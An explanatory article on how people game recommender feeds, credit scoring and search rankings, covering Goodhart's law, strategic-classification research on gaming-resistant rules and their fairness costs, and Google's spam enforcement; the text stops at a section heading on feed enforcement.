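# How users and content producers game recommender and decision systems, and whether the systems can stay aligned with them

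## Why people change their behaviour when a system scores them

Recommender systems are programs that choose which posts, videos or products a person sees, and in what order. Automated decision systems are programs that score people who apply for something, such as a loan, a benefit or a job, and the score decides or heavily influences the outcome. Both work from data a computer can record, but this data usually doesn't include what the operator (the company or agency that runs the system) wants to know, such as whether viewers are glad they watched or whether a borrower will repay three years from now. The system therefore uses a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the operator's real aim.

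People learn which proxies a system uses from official documents, from each other or by trial and error, and some change their behaviour in response. A video maker puts a shocked face on the thumbnail. A viewer skips a video they would like to see, to avoid being recommended more like it. A borrower pays down a credit card the week before a lender checks their credit. Each of these actions changes the data the system uses, and may weaken the link between that data and what it is meant to indicate. A system stays aligned with the people it serves as long as it gives high scores to what they want or deserve, which is hard to ensure when those people help to produce the scores.

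### From recorded behaviour to a ranking

A platform's managers may care about advertising income, user satisfaction or civic goals. These goals are little help in programming a system to pick the next post for a user, because nobody can trace the long-run effect of such a small choice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* gives this as the reason platforms rely on engagement, meaning recorded user actions such as clicks, watch time, comments and shares. Platforms can collect engagement data on every post a user sees, and users who engage are more likely to return and see more advertisements.

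To rank posts, the system first uses a fast, rough filter to cut the available posts to a few hundred candidates. A statistical model then estimates how likely the user is to engage with each one, in effect from how users with similar records reacted to similar posts. The program sorts the candidates by that estimate and makes some adjustments, for instance so that one poster does not fill the feed. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) writes the model as a scoring function *s(u, i, c)*, which gives the expected value of recommending item *i* to user *u* in context *c*, such as the time of day or the device. In one influential family of models, each user and each item has a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers, which the model learns from past interactions. The model multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results to get the score. The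 operator later retrains the model on data that include what the user did next, so clicking on a video also affects which videos the user is shown later.

In August 2026 the social network X published its ranking code and the weights it gives to different signals, according to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that goes through the code with the help of an AI model, explains how the scoring works. For each viewer and post, X's model makes about sixty predictions, including the chances that the viewer will like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it. The program multiplies each prediction by a fixed weight and adds up the results. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, a copied link 20 and a report −234. Suppose the model gives a viewer a 10% chance of liking a post, a 1%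 chance of replying, a 0.1% chance of copying the link and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. These four terms add up to 0.05 + 0.05 + 0.02 − 0.0234, or about 0.097.

According to the blog, the weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what other people have already done. The popular claim that one report cancels 468 likes is therefore wrong. A producer (anyone whose content or goods a system ranks) needs to raise the model's predictions, which depend on how people have reacted to similar posts before.

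### From an applicant's data to a score

A lender's system uses different data but has much the same structure. The lender uses records of past borrowers to fit a model that relates whether they repaid to the data on file, such as income, debts, payment history and, in some systems, how a person uses a mobile phone. It then uses the model to score each new applicant and accepts those at or above some cutoff.

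*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses a threshold rule as a general model of decisions by proxy. The decision-maker has a true goal *G* that it cannot act on directly, so it uses a measure *M* and selects whatever has *M* ≥ *c*, where *c* is the threshold. A feed works the same way, except that its threshold moves. X's program gathers a few thousand posts for each request, scores them and keeps the top 50, so the threshold is the score of the fiftieth post.

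A recommender platform learns of its mistakes sooner than a lender does. The platform sees within seconds whether a user watched a video it recommended, while the lender waits months or years for repayment and never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops tracking what it is meant to measure once people or systems aim at it. The British economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had begun to set targets for the money supply, and each country tended to pick the monetary measure that had shown the steadiest relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart concluded that any "observed statistical regularity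 will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it for control. *Goodhart's law* (2018), his later account, describes the remark as a throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The better-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", comes from Marilyn Strathern in 1997.

Goodhart explains that people under a new form of control usually have an incentive to adjust their behaviour to meet the target. He adds that the authorities who set the target also want to show success, and may ignore manipulation when they notice it. A platform that reports rising engagement to its investors is in a similar position.

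The American social scientist Donald Campbell noticed the problem independently and, according to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), before Goodhart did. Campbell argued that the more a society relies on a number to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt the number, and the more the number will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. This distortion matters a good deal for platforms, because a bad proxy changes which videos people make as well as spoiling the operator's data.

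A proxy can also fail when nobody is trying to exploit it, as in three of the four forms of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish. In the regressional form, a score is true quality plus random error, so picking the highest scores favours items whose error happened to raise their score. If quality and error are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, an item's expected quality is only half as far above average as its score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone, and treats this form as the easiest to counter because one can discount the scores to allow for the error. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that any inexact measure still leaves some gap between score and quality.

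In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, a relationship between a measure and a goal holds over the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. Watch time may track satisfaction over a normal evening but indicate something else in a user who has been watching for eleven hours. In the causal form, the operator's action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. A teacher who alters grades raises the measure without teaching students anything, and a platform that starts the next video automatically may likewise raise watch time without making users more satisfied.

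The adversarial form of Goodhart's law involves another party with their own goals. That party may know which measure the decision-maker will use and act in advance to exploit it. Or the decision-maker may create the problem by paying people according to the measure, as in the possibly legendary story of British officials in India who offered a reward for dead cobras and found that people were breeding them. Manheim and Garrabrant model this as adding the regulator's measure to the agent's existing goal. A platform that pays per view likewise adds views to the goals of everyone who posts there.

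The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category, and that the regressional form does not resemble what the original law was about. Both objections have some merit. Goodhart was describing people who adapt, and the people who adapt to scoring systems range from a cook trimming a recipe video to the owner of ten thousand fake accounts. Distinguishing regressional from adversarial effects is still useful, because more data will reduce random error but will not by itself stop people from responding to the next version of the rule.

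### Users, producers and applicants

Users want a feed worth their time, and engagement is an imperfect measure of that. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, who surveyed 715 X users on a standard list of 19 personal values and compared the answers with the posts in each user's feeds. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that anger them, and the ranking counts those replies as interest. This gives users a reason to be careful about what they react to, although the study doesn't prove that they would prefer a feed closer to their values. Survey answers are also an imperfect measure of what users want, and some people may sincerely want to read posts they disagree with.

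A strategic user chooses what to click, watch or like partly to shape later recommendations. Platforms openly invite some of this behaviour. When Twitter (now X) released code in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted that negative feedback carried a high weight, and concluded that users could improve their feeds by spending a little time marking what they did not want.

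Producers want reach, and often the income that comes with it. On a platform that ranks each post by predicted engagement, a large following helps less than it used to, and the score matters more. De Pasquale and colleagues observe that producers therefore shift towards formats and topics that are known to do well. The operator wants engagement too, so their interests overlap until raising the score no longer serves what the operator wants. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread until the company switched to watch time. Some advertisers use pictures of earwax and toenail fungus. The Knight First Amendment Institute suggests they do so because so few people click on any advertisement that a few clicks from the morbidly curious count as a success, however many other people the pictures repel.

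Applicants want the loan or the job, but the operator wants only applicants who will repay or do the work well. Hill, in *Gaming the System*, models this with a club that admits members by rule. Hill conjectures that however often the club refines the rule, it will always admit someone the club doesn't want and reject someone it does. If so, unsuitable applicants have reason to work on their applications, and so do suitable applicants whom the rule would wrongly reject.

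### When a change is worth making

A person changes behaviour when the gain from a better score exceeds the cost of the change. If *x* is what the person does now, *x′* an alternative, *V* the value to them of the outcome that each brings, and *C* the cost of switching, the condition is

*V(x′) − V(x) > C(x, x′)*.

A person changes their behaviour when the gain from a better score exceeds the cost of changing. That cost includes money, time, the risk of a penalty, and the loss of whatever the person liked about the old behaviour. The best response is the behaviour whose gain exceeds its cost by the most. Strategic classification, a branch of machine learning theory, starts from this inequality.

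When a system uses a cutoff, only people just below it gain enough from raising their scores to justify the effort. Suppose a lender accepts scores of 600 and above, the loan is worth $300 more to applicants than they pay for it, and raising their score by one point takes effort they value at $10. An applicant at 580 needs $200 worth of effort to gain $300, so they raise their score. An applicant at 560 would need $400 worth, so they don't. An applicant at 620 already qualifies and gains nothing from a higher score.

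Producers decide differently because their rewards are so uneven. According to figures cited by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the top fifth of an account's videos draw 76% of its views on TikTok and 73% on YouTube, and an account's biggest TikTok video gets on average 64 times the views of its median one. One success can therefore make up for many failed attempts. Success is also very hard to predict. In a 2016 attempt to predict retweets, the best model explained no more than half the variation and hardly beat a model that ignored the tweets' content. Since each attempt has a small chance of a large reward, producers have reason to prefer changes that take almost no time or money, such as a new title or thumbnail, over those that take a lot.

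Changing their behaviour takes users little effort and brings them little benefit. Marking a post "not interested" takes a second, and the reward is a slightly better feed later. Theory alone is not enough to predict how many people will bother.

### Gaming, improvement and fraud

A video maker who wants viewers to stay longer can improve the video, game the score or commit fraud. Re-recording a muddled explanation is improvement, because people stay when they can follow it, and the score rises along with the quality it is meant to measure. Asking a question in the title and holding back the answer until the last minute is gaming, because the score rises but the video is no better. Hiring a click farm, a business that uses workers or bots to imitate an audience, is fraud, because it falsifies the record of engagement. De Pasquale and colleagues attribute the trade in simulated engagement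 to the ranking advantage that early engagement gives a post.

Hill distinguishes gaming from fraud by whether it breaks the rules. Gaming follows the letter of the rules but defeats their purpose. The distinction is fairly clear at any given moment, but it changes over time because operators tend to rewrite the rules when gaming succeeds. Many services, for example, now ban bots that generate approval.

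The line between gaming and improvement is harder to draw, because it depends on what the score is meant to measure. Hill's definition depends on the operator's intention, which outsiders seldom know. If a platform wants watch time to sell advertising, the video that delayed its answer served the platform well, and only the viewer has reason to complain. Even when the aim is agreed, it may be unclear whether changing the behaviour changes the outcome the score is meant to predict. A borrower who starts paying the phone bill on time because lenders check may become a more reliable payer or may only look like one, and data on people who were not trying to impress a lender cannot show which.

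A capable applicant might rewrite a CV in the screening software's vocabulary. This is gaming by the definition above, because the applicant's skill has not changed, but the new score reflects that skill more accurately than the old one did.

### Four views and five questions

Proposals for keeping such systems aligned tend to change either what people gain from gaming them or how hard gaming is. One view is that an operator can predict how people will respond to a rule and choose one that still works when they do. Another relies on secrecy, detection and regular updates to make gaming harder and its rewards short-lived. A third blames what producers are rewarded for and would change it. A fourth holds that users game systems because they lack a better way to be heard.

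The disagreement comes down to five questions:

- Does changing the measure end gaming or only move it elsewhere, as people asked after Facebook changed its ranking in 2018?
- Does publishing the rule make gaming worse?
- Do users really steer their feeds, and do the feeds follow?
- If the operator retrains and people respond again, round after round, does the process settle down?
- Does AI make gaming cheaper than guarding against it?

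## The view that a rule can be built to withstand gaming

Some people think an operator can allow for gaming in advance. They see gaming as an ordinary response to incentives, like buying less of something when its price rises. They argue that operators run into trouble because they fit their models to data from people who had no reason to game, then use those models on people who do.

A rule designed to account for gaming should also still work once it is published. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) argue in *Strategic Classification* that secrecy is a weak defence, since details leak and outsiders can often work out a rule from its decisions. They look for rules that an operator can publish and that still sort people about as well as a secret rule would.

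### Choosing a cutoff with faking in mind

Pupils whose parents own many books tend to do well at school. A school could therefore use the number of books at home to choose among applicants, but parents who found out could buy books that nobody reads. Hardt and colleagues use this example to introduce a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a rule and the other then responds. The operator publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each applicant. Applicants see the rule and may change their data, and both sides know how much money or effort each change takes. The operator wants to accept the applicants who were qualified before any data changed.

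Suppose a lender knows that applicants with a true score of 600 or more will repay. A loan is worth $500 to each applicant and faking one point costs $10, so anyone less than 50 points below the cutoff will fake. If the lender sets the cutoff at 600, applicants with true scores between 550 and 600 fake their way in and many of the loans go bad. If the lender sets it at 650, an applicant at 590 would have to spend $600 to gain $500, and stays away, while an applicant at 610 spends $400 and comes out $100 ahead. The lender gets the applicants it wanted, though someone at exactly 600 only breaks even, so a careful lender would set the cutoff at 649. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) includes a smaller version of this calculation, in which moving a cutoff from 50 to 52 restores perfect accuracy.

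There may be as much faking as before, but different people do it. Unqualified applicants fake when the cutoff is 600, whereas at 650 qualified applicants have to exaggerate because the lender assumes that everyone does. The applicant at 610 was already qualified but has to pay $400 to reach the higher cutoff.

The method extends to rules that use many measures, as long as the costs of faking have a convenient form. In the simplest case, every possible set of data has a price, and moving from one to another costs the difference. Going from 50 books to 100, for instance, costs as much as 50 books. Applicants will choose the cheapest data that gets them in, so a rule's effect depends only on the price of that data. The operator can therefore rank all possible data by price and look for a single cutoff, as with the credit score. For each candidate cutoff, a program works out which past applicants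 would have found it worth paying to pass and counts how many of the resulting decisions would have been wrong. It then picks the cutoff with the fewest errors. Hardt and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, this comes as close as one likes to the best result that any published rule can achieve.

The best achievable result may still be poor. If books cost almost nothing, any family can own any number of them, so no cutoff will separate studious homes from the rest. The method works best when faking means giving up something valuable. The same researchers tested it on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to get past the filter also loses the income from that link. Their rule was more accurate than a standard one even when they assumed only a little gaming and a roughly correct estimate of what gaming costs.

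When costs have no such structure, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it efficiently in every case unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the best rule is intractable in general and defines a weaker target, a locally optimal rule.

The operator also needs to know which changes people can make. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (Hutton, Melrod and Shao, 2026) studies an operator that meets applicants one at a time and learns from its mistakes. If the operator knows which changes are possible, the number of mistakes it makes beyond those of the best fixed rule grows only with the square root of the number of applicants, which is the usual rate when nobody games. If it doesn't know, earlier results cited in the paper show that its mistakes can grow in proportion to the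 number of rules it is considering, which may be very large.

### Giving less weight to what is easy to fake

Many systems combine several measures to set something that varies by degree, such as a credit limit or a place in a ranking. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) work out how much weight each measure should get when people will adjust their behavior in response to the weights.

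Take a single measure, say the number of phone calls a person makes in a week. Person *i* would naturally make *xᵢ* calls. The operator gives a score of *a + βx* to anyone who makes *x* calls, where *β* is the weight on calls, and people want the highest score they can get. Moving away from their natural behaviour costs them *½cᵢ(x − xᵢ)²*, so a small change is cheap and each further call costs more than the last. The number *cᵢ* is low for people who find it easy to change. Person *i* therefore chooses *x* to maximise

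*a + βx − ½cᵢ(x − xᵢ)²*.

One more call adds *β* to the score and costs *cᵢ(x − xᵢ)*. The person stops when the two are equal, which happens at

*x = xᵢ + β/cᵢ*.

Substituting this into the rule gives a score of *a + βxᵢ + β²/cᵢ*. The first two terms are what the operator intended, and the last comes from gaming.

If everyone has the same *c*, gaming adds the same amount to every score. The operator can subtract that amount from *a*, which returns the scores to what they would have been without gaming, but people have still wasted their effort. On a feed, every producer would similarly work harder on thumbnails and the ranking would stay the same.

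If some people find gaming easier than others, it raises their scores more. With a weight of 3, a person whose *c* is 1 makes 3 extra calls and gains 9 points, while a person whose *c* is 0.1 makes 30 extra calls and gains 90. Two people with the same natural behaviour now have scores 81 points apart, and an operator who sees only the calls can't tell a talkative person from a skilful gamer. Halving the weight to 1.5 cuts this gap to about 20, a quarter of its size, because the points gained by gaming depend on the square of the weight, while the useful part of the score only halves. It therefore makes sense to reduce the weight on an easily faked measure, though often not to zero.

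With several measures, *x* and *β* become lists and the costs become a table *Cᵢ*, which also records whether changing one behaviour makes another cheaper to change. The response becomes *xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β*. If *yᵢ* is the score that the operator would give person *i* with full knowledge, the robust estimator picks the *a* and *β* that minimise the average over all people of

*[yᵢ − a − β·(xᵢ + Cᵢ⁻¹β)]²*.

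Ordinary regression minimises the same expression without the term *Cᵢ⁻¹β*, so it finds the best weights for how people behaved before the rule existed. The robust estimator includes the term to account for how they will behave once they know the rule.

Björkegren and colleagues built a simulation to show how badly ordinary regression can fail when people game a rule. Some people were ten times better at gaming than others, and the most informative of three behaviours was also the easiest to change. Ordinary regression gave that behaviour a weight of about 3, and its average squared error rose from 0.27 when nobody responded to the rule to 3,961 when people did. The robust estimator cut the weight to 0.5. Its error was 1.9 when people responded but would have been 9.2 if nobody had, so the operator gives up accuracy in the absence of gaming to protect against it. The same researchers later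 tested the estimator on 1,557 people in Kenya, where it also did better than standard methods.

Gaming can even help the operator when the people who find it easiest are the ones the operator wants to select. For example, a capable applicant may find it easier than others to rewrite a CV in the screening software's vocabulary. The robust estimator can use this because it accounts for who is good at gaming as well as which measures are easy to game.

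### Getting people to improve

In the models so far, every change in behaviour is faking. But Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) point out in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* that a rule nobody could influence would give people no reason to improve. They ask when an operator that sees only the results can get people to put their effort into the useful activity.

In their main example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Students can study, cheat on the test, or copy their homework from the internet. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark. Cheating and copying are each the fastest way to raise one mark, but matching the gains from an hour of studying takes 40 minutes of each, or 80 minutes in all. Studying is therefore the best use of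 time if both marks count equally, though cheating is better if only the test counts. In this example, where marks rise in a straight line with effort, any split that gives the test between a third and two thirds of the grade makes studying worthwhile.

The general condition for this example is that the two replacement times add up to at least as much as the studying they replace, or

*2/3 + 2/3 ≥ 1*.

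If cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the sum would be 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8. Students could then get the same marks in less time without studying, and no grading scheme could get them to spend all their time studying. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of replacement is the only obstacle. If some rule that gives higher scores for better results can produce the desired effort, a simple weighted sum of the results can too.

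Combining measures may make a rule harder to game if honest effort improves all of them but each has to be faked separately. A restaurant can pay for good reviews or pay people to check in on their phones, but serving better food increases both. A review site that balances the two gives the restaurant more reason to improve its food. Rules can also discourage useful behaviour. Kleinberg and Raghavan mention Virginia Eubanks's account of a child welfare risk score that counted a family's use of food stamps and public housing, which gave families a reason to avoid help they needed.

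To use these results, the operator must know which activities improve the outcome. *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) treats this as a question of cause and effect. It defines a rule as encouraging improvement if people's true quality is higher, on average, after they respond to the rule than before. In the paper's example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. This rule improves the applicants if contributing makes people better programmers, but if good programmers simply tend to contribute, it increases contributions without increasing skill.

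A rule can encourage improvement even if it uses measures that don't cause the outcome. A high exam mark doesn't cause knowledge, but students may study because that is the easiest way to raise the mark. How people choose to raise a measure depends on how hard each option is for them, as well as on what causes what. Miller and colleagues prove that any reliable method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to discover causes. Designing such rules is therefore at least as hard as working out causes from data, which is often very hard without experiments. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) reports that some researchers address this difficulty by experimenting with the rule while it is in use, and others by treating past changes to a published rule as natural experiments. Both methods apply to predicting a quantity, not to yes-or-no decisions.

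Improving is also usually harder than gaming. If both raise a single score by the same amount, everyone will choose the easier one. *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) treats this as a basic limit on any one-off test and proposes a series of gradually harder tests with growing rewards. Someone who improves keeps most of what they learned for the next test, while someone who games has to do it again with more effort. With a suitable series, a person who only improves does better in the long run than one who only games.

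A single cutoff can still encourage improvement if honest effort raises scores by more than gaming does. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a firm whose applicants can choose an easy trick that raises their scores by a small, uncertain amount or harder, honest work that raises them more. Applicants just below the cutoff rely on the trick, while those further below need the larger boost. A firm that anticipates gaming sets a higher cutoff, which leaves more applicants needing the larger boost. The firm does this purely for its own benefit, but some applicants become better qualified as a result.

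### Who pays for a robust rule

Raising the cutoff from 600 to 650 protects the lender but burdens honest applicants. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this social burden as the average amount that qualified applicants would have to spend to be approved. They assume that it costs more to look more creditworthy and nothing to look less so. They prove that any rule that is more accurate than the naive one after people respond also has a higher social burden. The most accurate rule has the highest burden of all the rules worth considering.

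The operator can also raise the cutoff only part of the way. Suppose the true scores of qualified applicants are spread evenly between 600 and 800. With the cutoff at 650, a quarter of them pay $250 on average, so the social burden is $62.50. With the cutoff at 625, an eighth of them pay $125 on average, so the burden is about $16. The lower cutoff lets in unqualified applicants with scores from 575 to 600, half the range that would get in with a cutoff of 600. So the lender gets half the protection for a quarter of the burden. Milli and colleagues recommend this kind of compromise for cases such as disaster relief, where people in real need are least able to prove it but an agency with limited funds can't ignore false claims.

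A compromise is harder to find when some groups start further behind or have more difficulty catching up. Milli and colleagues looked at 301,536 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Raising the cutoff therefore burdens creditworthy black applicants more on average, and the gap in burden grows as the cutoff rises. The size of that gap depends on how hard it is to raise a score by a point, which the researchers assumed rather than measured. A higher cutoff can also burden groups with identical scores unequally if one of them finds each point harder to gain. On social media, for example, wealthy people can buy followers while others have to earn them.

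Unequal costs also stop the lender from getting its decisions right. Suppose a second group of applicants pays $20 to fake a point instead of $10, perhaps because they have less free time, so they fake at most 25 points. The right cutoff is 650 for the first group and 625 for the second, but the lender has to use one cutoff for everybody. If it chooses 640, unqualified applicants from the first group with true scores of 590 to 600 get in, and qualified applicants from the second group with true scores of 600 to 615 stay out. Both mistakes add to an advantage that the first group already had. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, prove that the operator's best rule makes both kinds of mistake whenever one group has higher costs.

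Subsidizing the second group can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the lender uses a cutoff of 625 because most applicants belong to the second group. It then offers a subsidy that lowers that group's cost to $12.50 a point. Its members can now fake 40 points, so the lender raises the cutoff to 640 to keep out the unqualified. A member of the second group at 610 used to pay $300 to get in and now pays $375. Members of the first group also pay more, and those between 575 and 590 no longer get in. Only the lender gains, if the bad loans it avoids would have cost more than the subsidy. Hu and colleagues show that such cases exist in their model, and that often everyone, including the operator, would prefer that nobody could fake anything.

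Defenders of robust rules can answer some of these objections with their own tools. The formula of Björkegren and colleagues can include a term for what people spend on gaming, so an operator can choose a rule that leads them to spend less. Their estimator also gives less weight to measures that some people can fake far more easily than others, which are the measures that most favour the advantaged. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh add that rules meant to equalise acceptance between groups can weaken the disadvantaged group's incentive to improve if the firm ignores strategic behaviour. In their simulations, based on American credit score statistics, a firm that anticipated this behaviour met the same fairness standard and preserved the incentive.

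These answers show that an operator could design a fairer robust rule, but they don't give it a reason to. The lender benefits from accuracy and the applicants bear the burden, so a lender left to itself will choose a cutoff close to 650. The compromise at 625 probably needs a regulator, or an operator such as a public agency that treats the applicants' burden as its own.

### Whether people respond as the models predict

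The lender's cutoff of 650 is correct only if applicants know the rule and respond to it in the best way. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) tested this on 100 people in the United States. Participants had to advise a relative on how to divide 10 hours of preparation among the parts of a college application that an AI system would score. A bar chart accurately showed them how much each part counted. The first four hours on any part raised its mark by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. Some participants saw two parts, a CV and a cover letter, and others also saw an interview and a LinkedIn profile. The parts had similar weights for half of the groups and unequal weights for the other half.

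| Version of the task | Best answer | All 10 hours on one part | Other poor answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 21 | 0 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 14 | 1 | 10 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 5 | 3 | 16 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 1 | 1 | 22 |

When the weights were similar, 35 of 52 people found a best answer, often by dividing the time fairly evenly. When the weights were unequal, only 6 of 48 did. Most people spent too little time on the most important part and too much on the least important. In the hardest version, the best answer gave eight hours to the most important part and none to the LinkedIn profile. People gave the most important part about four hours, and 18 of them spent time on the profile.

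The survey participants had the complete rule in front of them, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee a best response. But the survey took about five and a half minutes and the relative was imaginary. People who need a loan have more time and can learn from others. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance novelists who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. People like these may get much closer to the best response than a lone survey participant.

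Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that clumsy gaming can help or hurt the operator. A qualified applicant at 610 who works on the wrong part of the application may fall short of 650, and the lender then loses a good customer. If this happens to more qualified applicants than unqualified ones, the lender would be better off if applicants gamed skilfully. This can be true even when the lender knows about people's mistakes and adjusts its rule.

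Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, try to build the mistakes into the rule. They use prospect theory, a psychological theory that people weigh losses more heavily than gains, judge results against a personal reference point and overrate small chances. They describe two ways a rule designed for perfectly rational people can fail. One is over-defence, where the operator guards against gaming that doesn't happen. If applicants weigh losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, a typical figure, a point that costs $10 to fake feels like $22.50, and they will fake only about 22 points to get a $500 loan. The cutoff of 650 then shuts out qualified applicants with scores between 600 and about 628. The other is under-defence, where people overrate their chances or fear rejection so much that they change their data more than the operator expected.

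In tests on census data, a rule designed for rational applicants was 78.5% accurate when the applicants were rational and 72.4% accurate when they were biased. Lv and colleagues' rule, which is based on prospect theory, was 75.3% accurate with rational applicants and 81.5% accurate with biased ones. The researchers simulated the applicants and gave them the same kinds of bias that the rule allows for. The results therefore show how much accuracy an operator can lose by having the wrong model of its applicants, but not that prospect theory is the right model.

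An operator may not need a theory of people's mistakes if it can measure what they do. Björkegren and colleagues estimate costs by paying people to change one behaviour at a time and recording how much they change it, so the estimates already include the effects of confusion and reluctance. The estimates don't have to be very precise. In their simulation, a robust rule built with costs set at twice their true values, and with no information about how one behaviour affects another, had an error of 10.8. This is several times the error with correct costs, but ordinary regression had an error of 3,961.

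Measurements of how people respond to a rule go out of date, though, as people learn more about the rule and find easier ways to satisfy it. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest starting with the naive cutoff and raising it gradually. In the example, the lender would begin at 600 and move towards 650 only as applicants learned to fake their scores, so that honest applicants would not face a higher cutoff before anyone had learned to game it.

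## The view that secrecy, detection and regular updates keep gaming in check

Most companies that run search engines and feeds expect people to find some way to exploit any ranking, and they try to make the exploits difficult and short-lived rather than look for a rule that works even when everyone knows it. They keep the details of the ranking secret (X, which published its code, is an exception), use software to look for people who game it, penalise the ones they find and update the system often. Some gaming still succeeds, but on this view a ranking only has to be good enough that most people find what they want.

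Imperfect enforcement might be enough to make gaming unprofitable. Suppose a spammer spends $3,000 on a website that tricks a search engine into ranking it highly, and earns $1,000 a month from advertisements. The site makes a profit only if it lasts more than three months. The search engine can miss some sites and be slow to catch others, as long as the average site lasts less than three months. Secrecy raises the upfront cost, because the spammer has to experiment to find out what works. Detection reduces how long the site lasts, and a lower ranking reduces its monthly income. If an update disables the trick, the spammer has to pay for a new one.

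Detection can also burden honest people less than a rule that adjusts for faking. When a lender raises the cutoff to offset faking, many qualified applicants have to do more to reach it. A detector that worked perfectly would place no burden on honest producers.

### Links and search spam

When Google launched in 1998, it ranked web pages partly by the links pointing to them, and links from pages that many others linked to counted for more. Links were a good proxy for usefulness while people linked only to pages they liked. Once site owners learned that links raised their rankings, they started buying and swapping links.

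Google's spam rules describe many of the methods. Site owners pay for links, send people free products in return for them, or agree to link to each other. Some use programs that create links automatically, or give away widgets with links hidden inside. Google allows people to buy links as advertising if they add a tag that stops the links from counting towards rankings.

In 2012 Google released Penguin, an update against link schemes, which Google said would noticeably affect about 3.1% of searches in English. According to Google's current documentation, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Rolling Out* (2026), a link spam update cancels any benefit that spammy links gave a site, and the site can't get that benefit back. An owner who bought the links has wasted the money but may suffer no further penalty. This approach also gives people less reason to buy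 spammy links to a rival's site in the hope that Google will punish the rival.

People also exploited links that somebody else had earned. According to Practical Ecommerce, a web address often keeps the value of its links after the owner forgets to renew it, so some search optimisers buy old addresses and publish new pages there. Google gives the example of casino pages on the former site of an elementary school. Other people place pages on a trusted site that is still running, for example by putting payday loan reviews on an educational site. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) announced bans on both practices, and on mass-producing pages to gain rankings, because all three had become more popular.

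Google enforces its ban on borrowing another site's reputation differently in the European Economic Area. Elsewhere, a human reviewer at Google can penalise the offending pages. In the EEA, Google may instead rank them separately from the rest of the site, so that casino pages, for example, compete with other casino pages on their own merits. This removes the unfair advantage, whereas a penalty is also meant to deter people from seeking it.

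Google runs its spam detection continuously and improves it in occasional updates. The September 2026 update was the fourth of that year, according to Daily Pakistan's *Google’s New Spam Update to Shake Up Search Rankings Worldwide* (2026). It took two weeks to complete, while the others took between 20 hours and three days. Google has also extended its rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers. A site that loses its ranking in an update may have to follow Google's rules for months before it recovers. This makes tricks less attractive to anyone with a real business to protect, but it matters less to a spammer who can abandon the site and start another.

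Outsiders can't easily tell how well the updates work. Google would not tell Search Engine Roundtable what share of searches the September update affected (*Google September 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out*, 2026). Independent tracking tools can show that rankings moved, but not whether the results got better. In comments collected after the June update in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google June 2026 Spam Update Is Done Rolling Out* (2026), one site owner who denied spamming reported an 80% fall in traffic, and others said they saw more spam in the results than before. These comments are weak evidence, since people who lose traffic are more likely to complain and may be wrong about whether they broke the rules.

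The continued use of links in search ranking is better evidence for the operators' view. In 2024 Google still described links as a ranking factor, about 25 years after people began trading them. Without enforcement, links would probably have become useless long before then. But Google doesn't publish how much weight it gives them, so they may be a much weaker signal than they used to be.

### How enforcement works on a feed

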